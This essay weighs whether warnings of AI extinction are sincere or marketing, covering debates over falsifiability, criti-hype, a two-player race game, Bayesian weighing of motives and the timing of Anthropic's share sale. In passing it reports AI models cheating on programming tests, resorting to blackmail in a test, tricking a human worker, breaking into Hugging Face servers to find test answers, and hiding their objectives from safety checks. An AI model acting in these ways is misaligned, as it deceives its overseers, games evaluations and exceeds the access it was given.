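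Fear of nuclear war has the same features. A few physicists foresaw the bomb, whose power almost nobody else had imagined. Many people expected it to end civilisation suddenly, within their lifetimes. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one, and twelve years later two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1950 he warned that "cobalt bombs" could spread deadly radiation over the whole Earth. Nobody built such a bomb, and Palladium considers contamination on that scale nearly impossible because weather spreads fallout unevenly.

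So the same man gave one accurate warning about nuclear weapons and one that was probably exaggerated, in much the same style. Palladium also dismisses nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine. This goes too far, since some climate scientists still estimate that billions would starve after a large nuclear war. The absence of such a war also doesn't show that the fear was baseless. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even.

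The year 2000 problem even had an exact date. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer could read 2000 as 1900. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 00 would get minus 60. Some people predicted that power grids and banks would fail at midnight. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

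*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) lists the year 2000 problem among predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. The wildest predictions did prove wrong, but the fault was real. In Sheffield, it caused a hospital computer to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for Down's syndrome risk. It is still unclear how much the repairs achieved, because some countries that did far less also had few problems. If AI development were halted and no catastrophe followed, it could likewise be hard to tell whether the warnings had been wrong or the halt had worked.

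### What separates a warning from a prophecy

The year 2000 warning, unlike Miller's, described a process that anyone could examine. People could read the faulty code, set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. Miller based his calculation on his reading of a verse.

The doom scenario has a mechanism, and researchers can test parts of it. They can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, estimate the returns to research, and check whether models break rules when they have the chance. The mechanism is vaguest near the end, where a superintelligence defeats humanity by unknown means. Palladium mainly complains that people who predict technological apocalypses show that a disaster is possible, then say it will happen soon. This complaint applies to anyone who treats Bostrom's arguments as a forecast, but less to *AI 2027*, which tries to estimate each step towards superintelligence.

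A good warning should also predict what happens before the disaster. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fails this test. They run Mechanize, a company trying to automate work with AI, and they open by noting that critics say their own work will destroy the world. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation could count against it in time to matter. They also say Yudkowsky and Soares's approach is closer to theology than science because it reasons at length about ideal, all-powerful beings that don't exist.

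Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that today's models are mostly helpful, which they say Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies is planning to poison everyone. They argue that although the cookies are consistent with such a plan, nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

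Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge in the 2024 essay, with a story about a fraudulent investment scheme. The scheme has paid its investors 20 percent a year, and its spokesman says anyone who trusts evidence should expect this to continue. Yudkowsky argues that an honest fund and a fraud in its early stages would make the same payments, so investors have to think about what produces them. He thinks the same problem arises with an AI that hides its goals until it can win, the possibility Bostrom warned about.

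Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has hidden goals, and expects it to pass a certain test equally often with or without them. Their estimate should stay at 30 percent however many times the model passes. Yudkowsky is therefore right that such a test can't show that a model is safe, but it can't show that the model is dangerous either, so his near-certainty has to come from other evidence or from theory. Investors have good reason to suspect a fund that pays 20 percent every year, because honest funds hardly ever manage it and many frauds have promised it, but there is no similar record of past superintelligences to judge from.

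As in their chess comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. According to a *Book review* on the site I'd Rather Be Writing, they compare the outcome to an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. The principle is sound, but people are sure that ice will melt because they have often seen it happen. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a statement from Yudkowsky's institute, offers a better standard. Climate scientists who forecast the year 2100 needn't predict tomorrow's weather, but they should be able to say something about 2040 and 2070.

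Yudkowsky's essay does contain an intermediate prediction of this kind. He describes five stages of AI and expects some models to reveal dangerous ideas clumsily before models can hide their goals well. Yudkowsky and Soares list apparent examples, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and others that cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human behaviour, which suggests that models pick up human motives rather than alien ones. That is a fair objection to the theory of alien goals, but a superintelligence with a human blackmailer's motives would still be unsafe. The prediction is also hard to disprove. Yudkowsky expects companies to train away the visible signs, so if the signs disappeared, he could say that training had only hidden them.

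Neither the whole scenario nor the claim that superintelligence will be safe can be refuted in advance, but people can still find evidence against the scenario's premises. If AI did nearly all AI research for several years and progress didn't speed up, a rapid intelligence explosion would look much less likely. If researchers learned to read a model's goals directly and found the intended ones in many models, the case for hidden goals would weaken too.

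Willingness to revise is the hardest of these standards to judge, because the Millerites revised their date more than once. Revising a prediction counts for little if people do it only after the prediction fails and leave the theory behind it unchanged. *AI 2027* does better, since its dates have been moved in both directions and the reasons published.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He changed his mind about something important when he gave up his early belief that superintelligence would be kind. But Shariatmadari notes that he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. He now avoids giving dates for superintelligence, which is honest if he doesn't know them, but also leaves no deadline by which he could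 be proved wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. On the page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to what someone might say on seeing a friend pick up a vial of poison. The comparison makes clear that they mean it as a warning. But people know what poison does because it has killed others. To answer Barnett and colleagues fully, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say in advance what evidence from a model weaker than a superintelligence would make them less afraid of the next one.

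## The argument that doom talk is marketing

Critics who speak of a digital rapture explain the fear of AI partly by religion, while others point to money, arguing that warnings of extinction help the companies that build AI and that this is partly why the public hears so many of them. Jacob Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt, but by early October 2026 writers had made the charge anyway, in outlets as different as Jacobin and the business magazine Fortune.

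### Criti-hype

Several of these writers use the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced it in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026) quotes the definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

Vinsel had academics and journalists in mind. Suppose a start-up boasts that its software can control what people think, and a critic believes the boast and writes that this is terrifying. That gives the critic an important subject and the start-up free confirmation that its product works, although nobody has shown that it does. *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a 2023 Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, describes a real case. Tristan Harris, a campaigner against social media, said that designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they hadn't intended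 to have. Vinsel objected that Harris had no evidence that designers could do this on purpose.

Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. He complained that critical academics prefer to study newly hyped inventions that few people use yet, and neglect technologies that already do harm, according to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary on the website of NEPC, an education research centre.

By 2026 some writers were applying the term "criti-hype" to the AI companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Under this definition only the industry can engage in criti-hype, while Vinsel's could also cover a critic such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sells no AI and wants to ban it but can still spread exaggerated claims about it.

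Neither meaning helps to decide whether AI could kill everyone. Hype is exaggeration by definition, so calling a warning criti-hype assumes that it is exaggerated. More usefully, the critics offer four explanations of how a warning could benefit the people who give it.

### Danger as proof of power

A warning about a product might also advertise what it can do. Jacobin introduced Seymour's article by claiming that insiders who talk of extinction are saying their work is "maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment. Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, connects this to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he argues that companies seeking the highest valuations in history need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology sounds more powerful than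 one that could end history. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can handle work emails. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks stories of escaping AI agents win press coverage and impress investors.

The idea was already familiar in 2023. Techdirt quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that OpenAI needn't worry about scaring customers away when it was selling "fearsome power". Weiss-Blatt found a precedent in the alarm about political disinformation on Facebook, which had helped Facebook's pitch to advertisers by making the platform seem able to persuade anyone of anything.

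Doom talk works as marketing only if people take danger as a sign of ability, are willing to pay for ability, and are not put off by the danger more than they are attracted by the ability. Taking danger as a sign of ability is reasonable for AI, because an agent that can break into a stranger's computers could also find the security holes in its owner's.

The last condition is more doubtful. Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, a June 2026 response to Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI, calls such publicity "doom trolling". It imagines Ford publishing a slick report which warns that its best-selling pickup trucks might start bursting into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows why a company would normally avoid such publicity, since a fire doesn't suggest that a truck has a better engine. Conitzer also wonders whether any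 company would build its marketing on how damaging its product can be.

AI is only partly different from the truck. It can do harm because of the same abilities that customers pay for, but failing to stay under control is a defect, like the fire. A bank might pay a lot for an agent that finds security holes but nothing for one that exploits them without permission. Coxon warned about loss of control as well as power, so the warning was a poor advertisement to customers.

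The argument that doom talk is advertising is more plausible for people buying shares than for people buying software, because investors have less reason to be put off by the risk of extinction. Shareholders suffer more than other people if their company loses a lawsuit, but no more than anyone else if AI kills everyone. A purely selfish investor comparing two companies could therefore ignore the risk of extinction and look only at what each might earn if humanity survives.

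Company documents can also make a model sound more frightening than the facts justify. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's training, tests and failures. OpenAI's system card for its 2023 model GPT-4 contained a much-repeated story about the model tricking a human worker into solving a test that websites use to keep programs out. The card left out the prompts and other help people had given the model. Quanta Magazine suggests a company might omit such details because these stories are "the best advertising money can't buy".

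This is a good example because the omission made the model look more independent than it was, and anyone can compare the two accounts. It shows that a frightening story was misleading, but not that OpenAI told it to sell anything. Quanta Magazine's other point, that companies publish system cards voluntarily, has been weaker since January 2026, when a California law began requiring some of this information from large developers.

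### The companies as guardians

Warnings might also help companies deal with governments. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of future catastrophe makes present harms seem small and the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they have built. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection from it.

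Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies' doom talk with how older industries behaved. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Even nuclear power companies, whose product really could cause a catastrophe, always played down the danger. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have discovered that playing up the danger of their own products works better.

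Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. Official documents on the risks of AI from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed the letter calling for a pause, but Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives among them paused. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He writes that within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

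Kayser-Bril also thinks Musk had used the same trick before. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that existed only on paper. Kayser-Bril says he did it to block California's planned high-speed railway. The state still started construction two years later.

A simpler explanation for the sequence in Europe is that ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, after the Commission's document and before von der Leyen's speech, could have changed politicians' view of AI without any strategy. The March 2023 letter also asked governments to impose a pause if the companies wouldn't agree to one, which is hard to reconcile with trying to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely. He finds it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

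Critics also disagree about which laws the companies want. Kayser-Bril expects them to seek weak or voluntary ones. The most popular version of the charge, according to Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), is regulatory capture, in which a few large, politically connected companies obtain strict rules that keep everyone else out. Alexander, a blogger and a co-writer of *AI 2027*, thinks every version of the charge is false.

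A company could reasonably want voluntary rules in one country and strict licences in another. But if a critic counts both weak and strict laws as evidence of the strategy, no law could contradict the critic's theory. Barnett and colleagues made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of AI. To test the guardian argument, a critic has to specify which rule a company wants and how that rule would burden its rivals more than the company itself.

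### Attention taken from present harms

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made an early and influential case that doom talk is a distraction. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, printed in Scientific American in February 2024, they listed harms that AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They accused company laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers instead.

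Bender repeated the point in an April 2026 BBC article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She said the warnings distracted from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious. They came just as Americans of different political views were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But they also came weeks after AI models broke into real computer systems, which would explain the timing at least as well.

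Warnings can also shift blame away from AI companies. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" in the Hugging Face break-in. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. People who talk about the agents as a force of nature may forget to ask why a company's security was so poor. Seymour goes further, saying that nothing went rogue because the models did what OpenAI had instructed them to do.

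Ball and Mitchell are right about who was responsible. But OpenAI had asked the models to solve a set of test problems, and the models inferred, without being told, that the answers might be on Hugging Face's servers. Ball also says the operators could have switched the AI off at any time "had they been paying attention". This is less reassuring than he intends, because the doom scenario requires only that people fail to stop an AI in time.

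The distraction argument assumes that time and concern given to extinction reduce what people give to present harms, and that lawmakers act on whatever the public is discussing. Surveys and legislative records could help test these assumptions. The argument also assumes that present harms deserve more attention than the risk of extinction. If AI really might kill everyone, someone could equally object that concern about wage theft distracts people from that risk.

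Hanna and Bender made that judgment openly by calling the danger imaginary. One of their reasons was that language models understand nothing, so asking them questions was like consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. That comparison no longer holds, since AI has helped to prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. Neither their list of harms nor Lennard's version depends on the comparison. Lennard wants governments to deal with known harms whatever the executives believe about unknown ones.

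### A flattering belief

Individuals can benefit from a warning even if their company gains nothing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article for *The New World*, Ball writes that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary people's understanding, and that these men now seem to believe it. They imply that AI is so dangerous because it comes from their "special genius", so each warning is also a compliment to the person giving it. Ball concludes that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of the danger.

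This argument works only if people like to think their work is momentous and believe pleasant things on weaker evidence than unpleasant ones. Both are plausible, and vanity may explain why insiders expect AI to change everything. But it doesn't explain why some of them expect AI to kill everyone, because a hopeful prediction would flatter them more. Ball himself mentions the prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. An engineer who believes that can feel just as important as one who expects extinction, and has much less to feel guilty about.

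People outside the companies can profit from fear too. Weiss-Blatt accuses some campaigners and non-profits of running "Panic-as-a-Business", in which fear brings in donations. She points out that the Musk Foundation supplied 3.5 million of the 4 million euros in the 2021 budget of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter.

### How a sincere warning can still be marketing

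Several critics accept that the people giving the warnings mean what they say. Neither Seymour nor Ball doubts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, are speaking in good faith. Serazio writes that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Lennard thinks speculating about what the executives believe is a waste of time. These critics object to the warnings' effects, so proof that a speaker is honest doesn't answer them.

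Honest people can produce a misleading overall message if someone else chooses which of them the public hears. Some employees of a company might think its product could destroy the world, while others think it is overpriced. If managers let only the first group talk to journalists, every statement is honest and the company still gets the publicity it wants. Seymour describes Hubinger's public estimate as "officially sanctioned". If he is right, Anthropic made a choice of this kind, though it may have allowed the statement because it thought the public should know.

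Investors can make a similar selection without meaning to. Suppose a hundred people want to start AI companies and ten of them sincerely believe that AI will either save or destroy humanity. If those ten give the most exciting presentations, they will get most of the money. A few years later, most heads of AI companies will hold that belief, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

Alexander's reply works better against the charge of a deliberate plot than against this one. He points out that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before they worked in the industry, so their beliefs can't have come from a motive they acquired later. Seymour himself lists fear of AI among the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015, which supports Alexander's point. But investors might still have chosen these founders partly because of what they already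 believed.

### If they believe it, why do they build it?

Newport rejects this middle ground between honesty and marketing, and calls the companies' conduct indefensible whether or not they believe their warnings. He argues that companies which truly believe their products might destroy the economy or the species are morally obliged to stop at once and do everything they can to stop the others. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

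A reader commented under Newport's article that he had left out the role of money. Fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks, and they kept selling them. Another reader pointed out that those companies hid the danger, while AI companies advertise it. The fossil fuel example still shows that a company can believe its product is dangerous and keep selling it, so continuing to build AI is weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its own warnings.

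The companies give a different reason, which is that careless people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. Seymour summarises this as "The risk is the justification". Conitzer's November 2026 paper examined part of this reasoning with a two-player game in which each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Participants at the meeting he had attended in October disagreed about whether the situation was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

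In Conitzer's game, a player who builds self-improving AI gains 1, and each project does an expected damage of r to both players. If neither builds, both get 0. Conitzer first assumes that two projects do twice the expected damage of one. He then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second project adds no risk. That would be true if self-improving AI either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which.

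The table gives one player's payoffs. The other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Risks | r | Both build | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Add up | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Add up | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Don't add up | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the risks add up and r is 0.75, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival builds, a player gets −0.5 by building and −0.75 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the player gets 0.25 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, so both players build and get −0.5 each, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

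When r is 0.25, both players still build, but now both are better off for it, since each gets 0.5. When r is 1.5, neither should build whatever the other does, because a project harms its own builder more than it benefits them. When risks add up, building always changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r. A player therefore gains by building when r is below 1, but if both build when r is above 0.5, both end up worse off than if neither had. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 0.5 and 1.

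If a second builder adds no risk, the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. With r at 1.5, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back, for a payoff of 0 instead of −0.5. A player whose rival builds should build too, because the danger exists either way and building at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither goes off to chase a hare. Conitzer thinks it is closer than the prisoner's dilemma to the argument companies use.

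Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours who share a house and like candles. If the builders used the wrong materials, a single candle would burn the whole house down. Neither neighbour would light one if they lived there alone, but if one always lights candles, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. Conitzer suggests they might have got into this position gradually, by first lighting candles too tiny to give off dangerous heat and then keeping the habit when only large ones were on sale. Similarly, AI companies may be racing towards self-improvement because racing was normal when models were weaker.

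The game is a reply to part of Newport's argument. A company could sincerely believe in the danger and still build, either because it is in the prisoner's dilemma or because it is in the stag hunt and expects its rival to build. It could not give this excuse if the risks add up and r is above 1. A company that puts the danger that high has to explain why its own project adds little to the risk.

Newport's moral objection still holds. The game has two players, but the damage would fall on billions of other people whom nobody has asked, and a choice that makes sense for a company can still wrong them. The game also gives every project the same risk, so it can't be used to test the companies' claim that a careful builder is safer than a careless one. It leaves out the possibility that a careful company speeds up the race by joining it.

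In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking a promise to stop, so somebody has to enforce it. Trustworthy inspectors might be enough in a stag hunt, because each company would keep the promise if it felt sure that the other was keeping it. A company that believes its own warnings should want enforcement or inspections, even though they would limit the company too.

### What a motive can prove

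A person can profit from saying something true. A locksmith who warns a street about burglars wants to sell locks, but that motive doesn't affect how many burglars there are. Conitzer thinks it natural to be sceptical when companies advertise the power of their technology, especially before a share sale, but after the break-ins of 2026 he considers it undeniable that AI poses a serious risk to computer systems. That risk was real even though companies had the same motive to exaggerate it.

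A motive affects how much weight a warning deserves, and the size of the effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to them, the danger is real in 50 and absent in 950. Suppose also that insiders would warn of danger in 90 percent of the dangerous worlds and, because warnings are good for business, in 60 percent of the safe ones.

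That makes 45 dangerous worlds with a warning and 570 safe ones. After hearing the warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at 45 out of 615, or about 7 percent. If insiders had nothing to gain and would give a false alarm in only 10 percent of the safe worlds, there would be 95 safe worlds with a warning, and the chance of danger would rise to 45 out of 140, or about 32 percent.

So a strong motive can remove most of a warning's value as evidence. If insiders would warn equally often with or without a danger, the warning is not evidence either way, and the listener's estimate should stay at 5 percent. The motive can lower the estimate below 5 percent only if insiders are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is one. A critic who concludes that the danger is unreal because the warnings are marketing needs this stronger claim, and none of the four arguments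 supports it.

These percentages are only illustrations, but facts about the speaker can help to choose between them. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving when he did, which makes a false alarm less likely, but he kept a stake in OpenAI. Marcus thinks Coxon can say what people at the two companies believe, but can't speak as an expert on everything he predicts. A listener could reasonably trust his reports of those beliefs much more than his predictions.

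More witnesses help only if they have different reasons to speak. If ten insiders give a warning, each with the 90 and 60 percent chances from the first example, and their decisions to speak are otherwise independent, a listener who starts at 5 percent should end at about 75 percent. If all ten speak because they share a workplace culture or a share price, they count for little more than one witness, and the listener should stay near 7 percent. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but warnings from a few researchers with no ties to the industry might add more evidence than another thousand employee signatures.

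Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Academics have less to gain from an AI company's share price, although Hanna and Bender point out that industry pays for a good deal of academic work on AI.

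People who dismiss the warnings can also have something to gain. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been spreading the claim that safety concerns are a corporate plot. He grants that well-funded groups also promote the fear of AI and deserve scepticism. Jensen Huang's company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so his dismissal of the warnings deserves as much scepticism as a warning from Anthropic.

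A speaker's motives are a reason to discount only the claims that listeners have to take on trust. Anyone can check Ord's mathematics or repeat a published test on a model they can use, whatever the researcher hoped to gain. Much of the evidence on self-improvement can be only partly checked. For example, the public has seen only part of METR's study of Anthropic.

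## What the record shows about who gains from the warnings

Knowing that someone could gain from a warning doesn't show why they gave it. Their behaviour is better evidence, because we would expect someone who meant the warning to act differently from someone using it as marketing.

| | If the warnings are mainly marketing | If the warnings are mainly sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Mostly people who get richer as AI companies become more valuable | People with and without money at stake, including some who lose by it |
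| When they warn | Around product launches, funding rounds and share sales | After new evidence of danger, whatever the business calendar |
| What companies do when caution is expensive | Keep the warnings and drop the caution | Give up sales, speed or a lead over rivals |

The table tests only the strong form of the charge, that people warn about AI because it makes them money. The right-hand column is just as consistent with the milder form, that sincere warnings also happen to bring in money.

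### Who gives the warnings

The heads of AI companies have the most money at stake. Dario Amodei is a billionaire because of Anthropic, and Elon Musk owns a large part of SpaceX. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* probably stood to gain from a successful stock market listing.

People who resigned have often given up money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Resigning can also have rewards. A former insider gets a much larger audience than a serving engineer, and Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that studies the danger.

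Some academics who warn about extinction have no AI product to sell. The best known is Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a donor-funded non-profit that researches safer AI, so he now has some interest in donors being afraid of AI.

Campaigning non-profits depend on those fears much more. Yudkowsky's institute and the Center for AI Safety would lose income if donors stopped worrying about AI. But they have no reason to make AI companies look good. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, days before the company's shares began trading. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters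 gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them.

Warnings therefore come from people with all kinds of financial interests, and from some with very little, which counts against the strong form of the charge. But this doesn't show whose warnings the public hears most, and a company head can get far more coverage than a professor.

Money seems to influence which remedy people propose more than whether they see a danger. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wants companies to slow down together instead, and wrote in his September essay that this would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

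That remedy suits whoever is ahead, because the leader keeps its lead if every company slows down equally. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he didn't think the industry should regulate itself.

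### Warnings and the business calendar

The practice of announcing a model and holding it back as too dangerous goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, saying that people could use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Between February and November, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

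Critics called the delay a publicity stunt at the time. The publicity certainly didn't hurt OpenAI with investors, but the company had no commercial product to advertise until 2020, and its warning was about misuse, not extinction. OpenAI overestimated what such a weak model could do, but outsiders would have had trouble telling an honest mistake from a stunt.

Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time and later helped found Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* describes a model the company hadn't released widely but was using with partners to find and close security holes. On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

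Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic sales to everyone outside the programme, at least for a while. It also introduced the company to organisations that would make valuable customers. The case for caution was stronger than in 2019 because models could break into real computers by then, but the restriction could still go in either column of the table.

The timing of Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI attracted more suspicion. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its listing document, and it published the essay on June 4. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers wondered whether the essay was a way to stir up hype. The essay favoured a pause only if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, so Anthropic would give up nothing unless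 its rivals did too. The blog post *Selling You The End Of The World* called the coverage "a lot of free marketing" and denied that Anthropic had seriously proposed a pause.

Anthropic or Amodei made four notable public statements in favour of slowing down between June and November. Next to the three main steps in the share sale, they look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Statement in favour of slowing down | Step in the share sale |
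|---|---|---|
| June 1 | | Draft listing document submitted |
| June 4 | Essay on self-improving AI | |
| End of July | Amodei signs *Pacing the Frontier* | |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay on pacing | |
| October 26 | | Listing document made public |
| November 19 | | Shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay on pacing | |

Two of the four statements came within four weeks of a step in the sale. About half the days from June 1 to November 30 (93 of 183) were also that close to a step, so if Amodei had picked his dates at random, we would expect two of the four to be. Four statements are too few to rule out a deliberate pattern, and a critic could reasonably count the whole year as preparation for the sale. But then any date that year would fit the charge, so the timing would hardly be evidence for it.

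New evidence of danger explains some of the dates better than others. The July statement and the September essay came soon after AI models had broken into real computer systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November announcement.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to list its "risk factors", the things that could cost shareholders money. Anthropic lists the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes.

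*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company also warned that it might become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, and that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

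These disclosures are weak evidence of sincerity, because securities law gives companies much more reason to include a risk than to leave one out. Shareholders can sue if managers hide a danger that later costs them money, while nobody is likely to sue over a listed danger that never arrives. A sceptical lawyer would therefore have advised Anthropic to mention extinction even if nobody there believed in it. Some people still took the disclosures as proof of sincerity. The State of AI, a news site, argued that talk of extinction had posed little risk to Anthropic, and had even been commercially useful, until the company had to put it in a document that carried legal liability.

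The length of the list is no better as a measure of belief. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing document, but those of Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, run to 50,400. Most of Anthropic's list deals with ordinary matters such as contracts for computing power. Chakravorti (2026) complained in the Fortune article *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company had little to say about risks to people other than investors.

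How Anthropic presented the danger is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If frightening investors were a good way to attract them, Anthropic would have had good reason to do it in the document it was using to sell them shares. The founders' letter does mention avoiding AI's dangers, but as part of the company's mission.

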